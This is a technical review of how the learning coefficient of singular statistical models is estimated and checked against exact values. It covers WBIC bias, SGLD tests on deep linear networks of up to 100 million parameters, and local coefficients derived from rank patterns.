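For reduced-rank regression, Imai used Watanabe's published Metropolis code and averaged the variance estimator's results over 100 datasets. The datasets had 10,000 examples according to the text and 2,000 according to the caption of the results table. The fifteen combinations of middle width and true rank, each from 1 to 5, have exact coefficients between 5.5 and 17.5. All the estimates were within 2.4 per cent of the exact values. They were almost exact where the width equalled the true rank: 5.50 for 5.5, 13.49 for 13.5 and 16.02 for 16. The largest error was an estimate of 14.65 for an exact value of 15, and twelve of the fifteen estimates were too low.

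The mixture estimates were too high and most of the reduced-rank estimates too low, so the direction of the error depends on the model. The overestimates were larger for a mixture of binomial distributions. Imai had only upper bounds on its coefficients, not exact values, but an upper bound can still show that an estimate is too high. For three components fitted to data from one, the tighter bound is 1 and the estimate was 1.29. For four components, the bound is 1.25 and the estimate was 1.66. If the bound holds for Imai's choice of prior, these estimates are at least 29 and 33 per cent too high, even with 10,000 examples and 100 datasets.

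### Which loss to subtract

Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, dealt with a systematic error in WBIC itself. On average, the total loss under the tempered posterior is

n·L_n(w0) + λ/β − ν(β)

up to terms that vanish as n grows. The quantity ν, the singular fluctuation, is always positive. It is β/2 times the sum, over all data points, of how much the log-probability of that point varies across the posterior. Because of ν, the average loss is too low, and WBIC makes the model look more probable than the leading terms of the marginal likelihood warrant.

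Imai tested a correction to WBIC that subtracts an estimate of ν, using measurements of 42 pieces of radiata pine. For a regression of strength on density, the exact log marginal likelihood is −310.13. WBIC gave −308.09 and the corrected version gave −310.10. For a second regression, on resin-adjusted density, the correction moved the estimate from −299.33 to −300.83, still above the exact value of −301.70. On the normal mixture with 200 examples, it removed a little over half of the error.

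The same term affects the estimate of λ. Multiplying the excess loss by β gives λ − ν/log n, so an estimator that subtracts the loss at the true parameter w0 comes out too low. In a regular model ν equals λ, because the posterior concentrates around the parameter that best fits the sample, which fits slightly better than w0. The expected shortfall is then λ/log n.

Watanabe's reduced-rank results show the size of the effect. For widths 3 to 6, the average total loss exceeded that of the true distribution by 71.1, 77.9, 83.3 and 87.7. Dividing by log 500 gives 11.4, 12.5, 13.4 and 14.1. These estimates are 15 to 17 per cent below the exact coefficients, a shortfall close to 1/log 500, or 16 per cent. Watanabe's estimate from the difference between two temperatures avoids most of this error, because ν is nearly the same at both and cancels. The variance estimator avoids it too. Subtracting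 the lowest loss on the sample also avoids it in a regular model. Using targets without noise has the same effect, because the true parameter then fits the sample perfectly.

### What limited data costs at a million examples

Even with a perfect sampler, the estimates have errors because the number of examples is finite. The figures in this part are calculated from the formulas with n = 10⁶, not measured in experiments.

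The random error is the term U·√(λ/(2 log n)) in Watanabe's theorem. Its standard deviation is less than √(λ/(2 log n)) if the model can represent the true distribution. For λ = 3/2 this bound is 0.23, or about 16 per cent of λ. For λ = 389,750, the coefficient of the ten-matrix network with ten million parameters, it is about 119, or 0.03 per cent. The random error grows only as the square root of λ, so it becomes a smaller fraction of λ as models get larger.

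In some models the term vanishes. Watanabe proved that U is zero for reduced-rank regression, including the example with two 2×2 matrices and λ = 3/2. When the true function is zero, this happens because reversing the sign of one matrix reverses the sign of every prediction without changing the population loss. Noise that lowers the sample loss at one set of parameters therefore raises it equally at the mirror image, and the effects cancel to leading order. The 16 per cent is the limit for a model with the same λ but without this symmetry.

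The multiplicity m systematically shifts the estimate by about −(m − 1)/log(nβ), which follows from the volume law. For a million examples, log(nβ) is about 11.2, so a model with m = 2 has a shift of −0.09, which is 6 per cent of a coefficient of 3/2 but negligible for a coefficient of 389,750. The formula is rough. For the loss u²v² at nβ = 10,000, it predicts an estimate of 0.39, while Cai computed 0.43.

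Imai's reduced-rank estimates are consistent with such a shift. With six inputs and six outputs, m = 2 whenever the middle width plus the true rank is odd, as it is in six of the fifteen combinations. Those six estimates were too low by 0.23 on average and the other nine by 0.09, a difference of 0.14. For the variance estimator, the volume law predicts a difference of about 0.21 with 2,000 examples and 0.16 with 10,000.

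More data reduces these errors very slowly, because they depend on the logarithm of n. Starting from a million examples, halving the multiplicity shift would take over 100 billion, and halving the limit on the random term would take 10²⁴.

By contrast, the shortfall from ν in a regular model is a fraction 1/log n of λ, which is 7 per cent at a million examples whether λ is 2 or 200,000. A test that subtracts the loss of the true parameter and uses noisy targets would therefore find a bias that is the same share of λ in large models as in small ones.

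These formulas all assume that n is large enough for the model, and a million examples is not many for ten million parameters. When n is large enough, the random term and the multiplicity shift matter mostly in small models, and the shortfall from ν stays a roughly constant percentage. A relative error that grows with network size must therefore come mainly from the sampler.

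## 2023 and 2024: SGLD on linear networks of up to 100 million parameters

The reduced-rank tests by Watanabe and Imai used models with at most 72 parameters, and their samplers used the whole dataset at every step. *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023) presented the SGLD estimator, which was designed for neural networks. The first version of the paper, from August 2023, compared the estimates with exact values only for models with two parameters. A test on linear networks of up to 100 million parameters followed in 2024.

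### Two-parameter models

In 2023, Lau and colleagues aimed only to give the more degenerate of two parameters the lower estimate, even if neither estimate was accurate.

Lau and colleagues first tested a model whose output was w1^a · w2^b · x plus noise of variance 1/4, with the true parameter at the origin. The loss is proportional to w1^(2a) · w2^(2b), so the exact coefficient can be calculated from a and b. Each run used 1,000 examples, γ = 1 and an SGLD chain of 10,000 steps. For comparison, they also sampled with the No-U-Turn sampler, a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that corrects for numerical error. The table gives the means over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

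| Loss proportional to | Exact λ | No-U-Turn | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1²·w2⁶ | 0.17 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.07) |
| w1²·w2⁴ | 0.25 | 0.19 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.12) |
| w1²·w2² | 0.50 | 0.33 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.14) |
| w2² | 0.50 | 0.41 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.11) |
| w1² | 0.50 | 0.43 (0.12) | 0.47 (0.13) |

Every mean is too low. No-U-Turn underestimates by about as much as SGLD in most rows, so the small dataset probably matters more than the sampler. For the two quadratic losses, noisy targets should lower the estimate by λ/log n, to 0.43. These SGLD chains used all 1,000 examples for every gradient, so the test did not cover the batch noise that SGLD adds in practice.

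In the second test, Lau and colleagues checked whether the estimates ranked two points in the correct order. The loss (w1 − 1)²·(w1² + w2²)⁴ is zero on the line w1 = 1, where the local coefficient is 1/2, and at the origin, where it is 1/4. They ran 500 repetitions with chains of 5,000 steps. On average, the estimates were lower at the origin than at a point on the line, and both sets clustered around their exact values.

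The largest model in the August version was a network of 1.9 million parameters that classifies handwritten digits. Its exact coefficient is unknown. The estimates were about 1,000 and varied little across 80 training runs, but they rose, possibly towards a limit, as Lau and colleagues lengthened the chains from 100 to 1,000 steps. The main runs used 400 steps, so they may have stopped before the sampler settled.

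In February 2024, Furman and Lau objected that such results do not show that the estimator is accurate for large networks. This was partly self-criticism, because Edmund Lau was also an author of the 2023 paper. By their account, that paper presented the estimator as a complexity measure inspired by the learning coefficient, without claiming that it measured the coefficient itself. They tested that stronger claim on deep linear networks and ran two smaller checks on networks with nonlinear units. A September 2024 revision of the 2023 paper added the linear-network experiment, listed Furman as a co-author and changed the title to *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Lau and colleagues published it in the proceedings of AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference, in May 2025.

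### Random networks with known coefficients

For each network, Furman and Lau randomly drew the number of weight matrices and the width of every layer, including the input and output. (They call the number of matrices the number of hidden layers, but in their formula it is the number of matrices.) They filled the matrices with independent standard normal numbers. To make the true function more realistic, they also reduced matrices to a random rank with probability one half, choosing the rank uniformly from the whole numbers between zero and the largest possible, inclusive.

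The ranges and sampler settings depended on the size class. In the table, the mean parameter counts follow from the ranges, and the last column is the number of runs the paper reports.

| Size class | Matrices | Widths | Mean parameters | Step size | Steps | Examples n | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1k | 2–5 | 5–50 | 2,600 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 99 |
| 10k | 2–10 | 5–100 | 17,000 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 10⁵ | 100 |
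| 100k | 2–10 | 50–500 | 450,000 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 100 |
| 1M | 5–20 | 100–1000 | 3.8 million | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 99 |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2000 | 17 million | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 93 |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3000 | 64 million | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 10⁶ | 54 |

The classes are broad and overlap. The 1k class allows networks with anything from 50 to 12,500 parameters.

It is unclear whether the recipe uses one coin toss per network or one per matrix. The difference matters for deep networks, because the rank of a product of random matrices is the lowest rank among them. With one toss per matrix, a network of 20 equally wide matrices would have about ten with reduced rank, and the lowest of ten random ranks is typically about a tenth of the width. Nearly all the deep networks would then compute functions of low rank, whereas half would keep full rank with one toss per network.

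The other detail is the scale of the weights, which cannot have been standard normal throughout. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each SGLD step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η·nβ·h/2, so the chain diverges if h exceeds 4/(η·nβ). This limit is about 1,100 at the settings for the 1M class. The smallest network allowed in this class has five 100×100 matrices. With standard normal weights and full rank, its curvature with respect to the first matrix is in the tens of millions, even if the loss averages over the outputs. Its chain would diverge almost immediately, but the paper reports 99 runs for the class. Furman and Lau presumably scaled the weights down, as common initialisation schemes do. Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero constant doesn't change its rank, so the exact coefficients stay the same.

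### Targets without noise

Each input coordinate was a random number between −10 and 10. The target was the true network's output with no noise added, so the true parameter w* has zero loss on every example. This removes the two errors that come from a noisy dataset, the random term U and the shortfall from ν. It also means a chain starting at w* can never reach a lower loss, so the relative error cannot exceed +1.

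Noise-free targets also make sampling easier. At w*, the gradient of the loss is zero for every example, so all batches give the same gradient there and nearly the same gradient nearby. With noisy targets, batch gradients would differ even at the optimum. The experiment therefore tests SGLD with batches, but with much less batch noise than a network trained on real data would produce.

Furman and Lau used batches of 500 and the usual inverse temperature β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 8,700 for the two smallest classes and 72,400 for the others. They kept only the last 10 per cent of each chain, which was 1,000 steps for the two smallest classes and 5,000 for the others. A whole chain was equivalent to 50 passes through the data for the two smallest classes and 25 for the others.

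The localisation strength was γ = 1 throughout. In a direction where the loss is flat, the pull towards w* would by itself give the samples a standard deviation of 1 around w*, but the chains were too short to spread that far. Noise of variance η per step spreads the parameters by √(η × number of steps), which is 0.07 in the three smallest classes and 0.03 in the two largest. In flat directions, then, the samples stayed near w* because the chains were short, and the pull had almost no influence.

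### Scatter plots and relative errors

Furman and Lau plotted the estimates against the exact global coefficients on logarithmic axes, from about 100 to 1 million. The points in all six size classes follow the diagonal, which marks perfect agreement. They concluded that the method is accurate up to 100 million parameters.

Moderate errors are hard to see on logarithmic axes. On an axis that spans a factor of 10,000, an estimate that is 30 per cent too high moves a point by less than 3 per cent of the axis's length. Furman and Lau therefore added a plot on linear axes for each class, and a plot of every network's relative error against its parameter count. The error axis of the latter runs from −0.75 to 0.75, which covers estimates from a quarter of the reference value to 1.75 times it.

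Neither version of the paper gives the mean error or its spread for any size class. The plots show that the estimates have the right order of magnitude over a wide range of sizes, which is far more than the 2023 tests showed, but are not enough to support a claim as precise as "within 5 per cent at 10 million parameters".

Furman and Lau also published the loss over time and the average acceptance probability for one sample network in each class. The acceptance probability is the probability that an exact sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), would accept the step SGLD just made. Here it serves only as a check on numerical error. The next table lists these values next to the range of exact coefficients in the linear plots.

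| Size class | Exact λ, up to about | Parameters of sample network | Mean acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1k | 800 | 1,040 | 0.91 |
| 10k | 2,000 | 12,073 | 0.91 |
| 100k | 80,000 | 181,280 | 1.00 |
| 1M | 200,000 | 1,431,863 | 0.90 |
| 10M | 1.5 million | 4,428,688 | 0.83 |
| 100M | 1.25 million | 60,384,900 | 0.53 |

The largest networks do not have the largest coefficients, because they are deeper and so more likely to contain a narrow layer or a low-rank matrix.

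Furman and Lau recommend an average acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95. The sample networks in the two largest classes fall below this range. A histogram of all the runs also has a tail of low values, and Furman and Lau warn that the estimates in this tail may be poor. But acceptance depends on the total numerical error over all parameters, so it falls as a network grows even if the error per parameter stays the same. An acceptance probability of 0.53 at 60 million parameters is therefore stronger evidence of error in the chain as a whole than of a large relative error in λ̂.

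The loss traces are another reason for caution with the largest networks. The sampled loss stays below about 0.15 in the four smaller networks but rises to about 3 in the two largest. This follows from the estimator, which makes the average rise in loss equal to λ̂/(nβ), or about 14 for a coefficient of 1 million. The volume law that defines λ holds in the limit as the excess loss goes to zero, and with a million examples, the samples from such a network are not very close to that limit.

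### Starting from a trained network

To match how researchers use the estimator, Furman and Lau repeated the experiment from minima found with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. They trained each network for 50,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, then ran SGLD from the result. The scatter plot looks much like the first one, and they saw no harm from using the same data for both training and SGLD.

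This conclusion is weaker because the targets had no noise. Every network was trained on far more examples than it had inputs, so the training loss is zero only if the product of the matrices equals the true matrix. Any parameter that fits the training data perfectly is therefore also optimal for the population, and reusing the data cannot bias the estimate. With noisy targets, the best fit to the sample differs from the best fit to the population, and this experiment does not cover that case. It does test whether the estimator stays accurate when training is imperfect. If SGD leaves a loss of 0.001, subtracting it lowers the estimate by about 72 when n is a million, which is small for a coefficient in the tens of thousands.

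In another experiment, Furman and Lau tracked the estimate during training. They used networks with five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of equal width, and 10,000 noise-free examples from a fixed 5×5 matrix of rank 5. They used small initial weights, with which training tends to pass close to a series of saddle points, where the loss is nearly flat but not at a minimum. The effective rank of the network rises from one saddle point to the next. At each checkpoint, they generated new targets from the current network, so that its parameters were a global minimum. The chains had only 100 steps. The estimate rose whenever the training loss dropped.

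The exact global coefficient does not change during these rises. If the hidden layers have more than 10 units, Aoyagi's theorem gives 12.5 for every true rank from 0 to 5, the same as for a single 5×5 matrix. The rises are likely due to the short chains. With a step size of 10⁻⁶, the noise moves each parameter by only about 0.01 in 100 steps. While most weights are still small, the loss barely changes over that distance, so the estimate is low. As the weights grow, the same movement raises the loss more, so the estimate rises. The estimate can therefore detect a new stage of training without measuring λ, which is its intended use in the 2023 paper. Furman and Lau point out that in linear networks these stages are already visible in the training loss.

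### Step sizes and missing runs

According to Furman and Lau, the step size matters more than any other setting. If it is too small, the chain does not settle and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, and eventually the chain diverges until the computer can no longer represent the numbers. At some step size in between, the errors usually cancel on average. Someone who knows the exact coefficients can find that step size by trial and error, even if the chain samples the wrong distribution.

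Furman and Lau tuned the settings once for each size class. They followed their own recommendations, which combine the acceptance probability with a visual check that the loss has stopped rising. However, they had developed these recommendations on linear networks, where known values gave them "strong feedback on our experimental procedures". The experiment is therefore not a blind test of the recommendations, which would require choosing the step size without using any exact value and only then comparing the estimates with the exact values.

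Furman and Lau also found no setting that works at every scale. Their step size is 25 times smaller for the largest class than for the smallest, and they advise tuning it again for each model size. They suggest that a better way of scaling weights with width might make this unnecessary. The paper recommends a larger step when the acceptance probability is too low, but this is backwards, because a larger step increases the numerical error and lowers acceptance further.

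Some chains diverged, and these runs are missing from the results. Furman and Lau explain that their computing budget determined the number of runs and that some runs failed because the chains "blew up", but they do not report how many runs are missing for each reason. If they planned 100 runs in each class, then at most one failed in each of the four smaller classes, 7 in the 10M class and 46 in the 100M class. The budget probably accounts for some of the 46, since networks of that size take a lot of computation.

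Dropping diverged runs makes the results look better in two ways. First, a diverging chain produces either no number or an estimate that is far too high, so dropping it removes the most negative relative errors and narrows the spread. Second, with one step size for a whole class, the networks with the steepest loss are the most likely to diverge and be dropped, so the remaining networks are not a random sample. Chains that became unstable without failing completely stay in the plots and may be part of the low tail in the histogram of acceptance probabilities.

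A later experiment by Hitchcock and Hoogland suggests that the missing runs matter. They recorded the share of failed chains at every step size and found that a significant fraction had diverged where SGLD's average error was close to zero. In 2024, nobody had published such a count for linear networks. For chains that diverge or move into regions of lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, with gradually smaller steps and a longer chain.

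### The global coefficient as a reference

The exact values in the scatter plots are global coefficients from Aoyagi's theorem, but the estimator measures the local coefficient at the point where the chain starts. The global coefficient is only a lower bound on the local one, as Hitchcock and Hoogland later pointed out. Furman and Lau acknowledged the difference and expected the two values to be close for linear networks, but they were not certain.

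The bound is exact for networks in which no matrix has a reduced rank. The true function then has the highest rank that the narrowest layer allows, and all optimal parameters have the same coefficient. The two values can differ only when the recipe reduces the rank of a matrix, which makes the true rank lower than the narrowest width.

For example, the recipe can produce a network of two 5×5 matrices in which the first is reduced to rank zero and the second keeps full rank. The true function is then zero. Near this parameter, the loss is a quadratic function of all 25 entries of the first matrix, so the local coefficient is 25/2 = 12.5. The global coefficient is only 9.5, because other parameters that also give the zero function are more degenerate. An exact estimate of the local coefficient would therefore appear in the plots as a relative error of −0.32.

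## An exact value for each parameter of a linear network

A linear network can compute the same function with many different parameters, because many different sequences of matrices have the same product. The population loss is equal at all these parameters, but it can rise differently around each one, so their local learning coefficients can differ. In the 5×5 network, for example, one parameter has a local coefficient of 12.5, while the global coefficient is 9.5. To check a sampler's estimate against the exact value, a tester needs the coefficient at the parameter where the sampling chain starts.

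### Two 2×2 matrices, point by point

Take again the network y = BAx with two 2×2 matrices and a true function of zero. A parameter is optimal when BA = 0, and the global coefficient is 3/2. The ranks of A and B then add up to at most 2. Swapping the ranks of A and B does not change the coefficient, which leaves four cases:

- If A = 0 and B is invertible, B stays invertible nearby. The loss then lies between two fixed positive multiples of the sum of the squares of A's four entries, so λ = 4/2 = 2.
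- If A and B both have rank one, three entries of BA give three independent conditions. Near such a point the fourth entry is a combination of the other three, so λ = 3/2.
- If A = 0 and B has rank one, suitable coordinates turn the loss into a1² + a2² + t²(a3² + a4²), where t measures how far B is from rank one. The first two squares contribute 1. The product contributes the smaller of 1/2 and 1, so λ = 3/2.
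- If both matrices are zero, the earlier blow-up calculation applies, and λ = 3/2.

The table compares these values with the number of curved directions, the independent directions in which the loss rises quadratically. This number is the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

| Ranks of A and B | Curved directions | Local λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 3/2 |
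| 0 and 1 | 2 | 3/2 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 3/2 |

Half the number of curved directions, which is half the rank of the Hessian, equals λ in the first two rows and is less than λ in the others. Muta and Imaizumi (2026) proved in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* that it never exceeds λ at any local minimum.

They also worked out local coefficients for reduced-rank regression of any size, at three optimal parameters. In their numerical example, the network has three inputs, two hidden units, ten outputs and a true matrix of rank 1, so it needs only one hidden unit. The coefficient depends on how the spare unit is connected:

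- If the spare unit has output weights but no input weights, λ = 7.
- If it has input weights but no output weights, λ = 10.5.
- If it has neither, λ = 7.

Fitting the true function takes 12 conditions. If the spare unit reads the input, it adds ten more, one for each of its output weights, so that it doesn't change the function. One of these overlaps with the first 12, so the total is 21, and half of that is 10.5. If the spare unit is connected only to the output, the added conditions apply to its three input weights. One again overlaps, so the total is 14. If the unit is disconnected on both sides, the Hessian has rank 12, and the quartic part of the loss adds 1 to λ.

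### Grading against the global value

Suppose a sampler starts at a 2×2 parameter with A = 0 and B invertible, where the exact local learning coefficient is 2. If a tester used the global value of 3/2 instead, a perfect estimate would get a relative error of −0.33, as if it were 33 per cent too high, while an estimate of 1.5, which is 25 per cent too low, would get a relative error of 0.

Comparing local estimates with the global coefficient always distorts the results in the same direction, because the global coefficient is the smallest local one. An accurate sampler appears to overestimate, and a sampler that underestimates can appear accurate.

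The distortion has a limit. Fixing a d×d product imposes at most d² conditions, so no optimal parameter of a network with equal widths has a local coefficient above d²/2. The ten-matrix network with a width of 1000 and a true rank of 300 has a global coefficient of 389,750. Its largest local coefficient is 500,000, which occurs where one matrix has rank 300 and the other nine are invertible. A perfect estimate at such a parameter would receive a relative error of −0.28 if it were compared with the global coefficient. When the true function is zero and the network has at least as many matrices as its width d, the highest local coefficient is 2d/(d + 1) times the global one. This ratio approaches 2 only if the width grows along with the depth.

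Unequal widths allow larger gaps between the local and global values. Muta and Imaizumi considered three matrices with layer widths 5, 3, 2 and 1 and a true function of zero, and set one matrix to zero at a time. By their formulas, the coefficient is 1 if the last matrix is zero, 3/2 if the middle one is and 5/2 if the first one is. They print 1/2 instead of 1, but the Hessian has rank 2 where the last matrix is zero, so 1/2 would contradict their theorem. The global value is 1, so a correct estimate of 5/2 would have a relative error of −1.5 when compared with it.

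### Changes of basis and orbits

A general method has to cover every chain of matrices. In 2024, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi supplied the geometry for such a method, using tools from the algebra of chains of linear maps.

They begin with changes of basis. For each layer i, choose an invertible matrix P_i and replace every weight matrix W_i by

P_i · W_i · P_(i−1)⁻¹

Replacing each weight matrix W_i with P_i W_i P_{i-1}^{-1}, where the P_i are invertible matrices, describes each layer's activity in new coordinates. In the product W_N···W_1, each inner P_i cancels against its inverse, so only P_N and P_0 affect the function. A parameter's orbit is the set of all parameters that such changes can reach from it. The local learning coefficient is the same throughout an orbit if the loss at each parameter is measured against the function that parameter computes, because a change of basis is smooth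 and invertible and keeps the loss within fixed positive multiples of its original value.

Two parameters are in the same orbit exactly when they have the same rank pattern, which consists of the numbers r_ij for layers i ≤ j. For i < j, r_ij is the rank of the product W_j···W_(i+1), which maps layer i to layer j, and r_ii is the width of layer i. A pair of 2×2 matrices with product zero has one of six rank patterns.

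Every orbit also contains a network of partial permutation matrices, whose entries are all 0 or 1 with at most one 1 in each row and column. Such a network is easy to draw. Each layer is a column of dots, and each 1 is a line from a dot to a dot in the next column. The lines join up into wires that start at some layer i and end at some layer j. A single unconnected dot also counts as a wire. The number of wires from i to j is

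m_ij = r_ij − r_(i,j+1) − r_(i−1,j) + r_(i−1,j+1)

where any term that refers to a layer outside the network is zero. Algebraists call this table of counts a Kostant partition. It contains the same information as the rank pattern, since r_ij is the number of wires that pass through both layer i and layer j.

The wires give the codimension of the orbit, the number of independent conditions that define it. One counts the pairs of wires in which the second wire

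- starts after the first one starts, but at most one layer after the first one ends, and
- ends after the first one ends.

When both 2×2 matrices have rank one and BA = 0, there are four wires: an unconnected input dot, a wire from the input to the middle layer, a wire from the middle layer to the output, and an unconnected output dot. Three pairs meet the conditions, so the codimension is 3, as in the direct calculation.

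### From a rank pattern to a coefficient

An arbitrarily small change to the weights can raise a rank but cannot lower it. A parameter with rank pattern R therefore lies in or on the border of exactly those orbits whose ranks are all at least those in R. With the true rank fixed at r, the patterns in which no other rank can increase give the components of the set of optimal parameters, which are the pieces not contained in any larger piece.

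For equal widths d, the local coefficient at a parameter W is then

λ(W) = ½·[r(2d − r) + C(W)]

where C(W) is the smallest codimension among the orbits that form the components through W. The term r(2d − r) counts the conditions for computing one particular matrix of rank r and not just any matrix of that rank.

In the 2×2 example, the components have codimensions 4, 4 and 3. A parameter with A = 0 and B invertible lies on only one component, with codimension 4, so λ = 2. The parameter with both matrices zero lies on all three components, and the smallest codimension, 3, gives λ = 3/2.

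With equal widths, the components have a simple description. Suppose that a wire starts after the input layer and ends before the output layer. Another wire must have ended just before it started, and joining the two raises a rank without changing r. In a component, every wire therefore touches the input or the output layer. Exactly r wires run the whole way, and the other d − r wires that start at the input each break at some matrix. If v_k of them break at matrix k, then the v_k add up to d − r and the codimension of the orbit is

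½·[(d − r)² + v_1² + … + v_N²]

The component passes through W if, for every run of consecutive matrices, the v_k in the run add up to at most d minus the rank of the run's product. The local coefficient therefore depends on how evenly the breaks can be spread over the matrices within these limits.

Take three 6×6 matrices and a true rank of 3, so that three wires break:

| Most even split of the breaks | Example of a parameter | Local λ |
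|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | every matrix and every partial product has rank 3 | 16.5 |
| 2, 1, 0 | ranks 4, 4 and 6, with W_2·W_1 of rank 3 | 17 |
| 3, 0, 0 | ranks 3, 6 and 6 | 18 |

The first value is the global coefficient. Evenly spread breaks give exactly the global formula for equal widths, including the extra term that appears when N does not divide d − r.

### How much of the local formula is proved

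Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved that the global coefficient λ is half the codimension, but did not prove this for the local coefficient. They wrote that they expected the same to hold at every optimal parameter and planned to return to the question. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the local version as a theorem but cite the global result for it.

For two matrices, the local version follows from the 2005 theorem. Near any optimal parameter, a change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of squares plus the squared norm of a smaller matrix product, whose two factors are both zero at that parameter. The 2005 formula applies to that product.

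*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) uses the same kind of splitting for LoRA, which fine-tunes a network by adding a trained low-rank product BA to a frozen weight matrix. The paper approximates the network as linear in this update. If the data can distinguish all the relevant low-rank updates, the coefficient is that of reduced-rank regression. Otherwise there are additional optimal parameters, and the smallest local coefficient may occur where BA has a different rank from the true update, in which case the coefficient at the true update is not the global one.

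For three or more matrices, the local formula is a proved upper bound on λ, because λ never exceeds half the codimension at a point. The global coefficient and half the Hessian rank are lower bounds. If the formula were wrong at some point, the reference value there would be too high, and an accurate sampler would appear to underestimate λ.

The reference values for the most degenerate parameters do not depend on this open question. The coefficient at an optimal parameter on the border of an orbit is at most the coefficient in that orbit. A parameter whose partial products all have rank r is on the border of every other orbit with the same true rank, so it must have the global coefficient, which Aoyagi's theorem gives.

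### Special and generic parameters

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned this theory into a benchmark in 2025. Feedback from Pepin Lehalleur on an earlier version led them to separate special parameters, which have the global coefficient, from generic ones, which are usually less degenerate. For each network, they draw the number of matrices N and one common width d uniformly from a range:

| Size class | Parameters tested | Matrices | Width |
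|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | special and generic | 2–5 | 5–50 |
| 100K | special | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| 1M | special | 2–20 | 100–1000 |
| 10M | special | 2–20 | 500–2000 |
| 100M | special | 2–40 | 500–3000 |

For a special parameter, the true rank r is drawn uniformly between 0 and d/2. Every weight matrix starts as a diagonal matrix with r ones followed by zeros, so the first r input coordinates pass through the whole network unchanged and all other units are unconnected.

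To generate a generic parameter, Hitchcock and Hoogland choose the number of ones in each matrix separately, uniformly from 1 to d, and randomly shuffle the matrix's rows and columns. They redraw the matrices until the product is not zero. This procedure can also produce a special parameter, but rarely does.

In both cases, a random change of basis turns the zeros and ones into ordinary-looking weights without changing the rank pattern. Each change-of-basis matrix P_i is a product U·S·V, where U and V are random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and S is diagonal with entries exp(t), with t drawn uniformly from −1/2 to 1/2. The singular values of P_i, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions, are therefore all between 0.61 and 1.65. Hitchcock and Hoogland chose this range by trial and error to keep the weights numerically stable.

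The bounds also hold for deep networks. Because the inner matrices P_i cancel, a product of consecutive weight matrices stretches any direction by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, at any depth. If the weight matrices were independent and random, these products could grow with depth and make the loss very steep.

Given the layer widths and the rank, the global formula gives λ for a special parameter. For a generic parameter, Hitchcock and Hoogland read the rank pattern off the partial permutation matrices, before the change of basis. They then search for the components through the parameter with an integer optimisation program, which works as follows:

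1. The unknowns are the entries of a rank pattern S. Each must be at least as large as the matching entry of the parameter's own pattern. The true rank stays at r, and all the wire counts m_ij must be non-negative.
2. The solver maximises the sum of the entries, which yields one component.
3. A new constraint requires at least one entry to exceed its value in that solution, and the solver runs again.
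4. When no solution remains, the list of components is complete, and the smallest codimension gives λ.

### Why exact generic values stop near 10,000 parameters

Each optimisation problem can in the worst case take time exponential in the number of unknowns, but Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the main obstacle was the number of components, which grows too fast. Each component requires another run of the solver, so they limited the generic tests to networks of about 10,000 parameters. The largest network that the ranges allow has five 50×50 matrices, or 12,500 parameters.

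In the wire description, each component corresponds to one way of distributing d − r breaks over N matrices, so a network has (d − r + N − 1 choose N − 1) components. A network of two 2×2 matrices has 3 components when the true function is zero, and one of five 50×50 matrices has 135,751 when the true rank is 10. A network of ten 200×200 matrices with a true rank of 50 has 400,000 parameters but about 10¹⁴ components. A generic parameter lies on only some of these, but the number still soon becomes unmanageable.

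The benchmark is limited in size because it lists the components one by one. The coefficient depends only on the smallest codimension, which a single optimisation over the splits v_1, …, v_N can find. Using this optimisation instead should give exact values for much larger generic parameters, subject to the same unproved step in the local formula.

### The multiplicity of special parameters

Hitchcock and Hoogland remark that special parameters have a multiplicity above one and lie where many components meet, but the multiplicity is m = 1 when the parameter is two 2×2 zero matrices. This parameter is special, with r = 0, and lies on all three components. The 2005 formula gives m = 1 because the three widths and the true rank add up to an even number, and the blow-up calculation gave the same value.

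The equal-width formula implies that the same is true of every special parameter for which N divides d − r. This happens for about half of networks with two matrices and about one in twenty with 20 matrices, so the remark is right for most deep networks but not for all special parameters. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's version of the multiplicity formula omits the final "+ 1", so it gives an impossible value of 0 when N divides d − r.

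## 2025: five samplers graded against exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran five sampling algorithms on deep linear networks whose local learning coefficients are known. They measured how close each sampler's estimate came to the exact value and how much its accuracy depended on the step size. This dependence matters because outside linear networks there is rarely an exact value to use when tuning the step size.

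### Networks and settings

The tests at special parameters use four size classes with the approximate names 100K, 1M, 10M and 100M. Based on the ranges of depth and width, networks in these classes average about 550,000, 4 million, 19 million and 75 million parameters. The tests at generic parameters use one class of much smaller networks, which average about 3,000 parameters by the same estimate.

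Hitchcock and Hoogland used 100 networks in each experiment and tested every sampler at a range of step sizes. The other settings match those of Furman and Lau for large networks: a million examples, batches of 500, β = 1/log n, γ = 1 and chains of 50,000 steps, the first 90 per cent of them burn-in. Each chain starts at the exact optimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran only one chain per network so that they could test more networks. The spread in their results therefore reflects both the randomness of single chains and real differences between networks.

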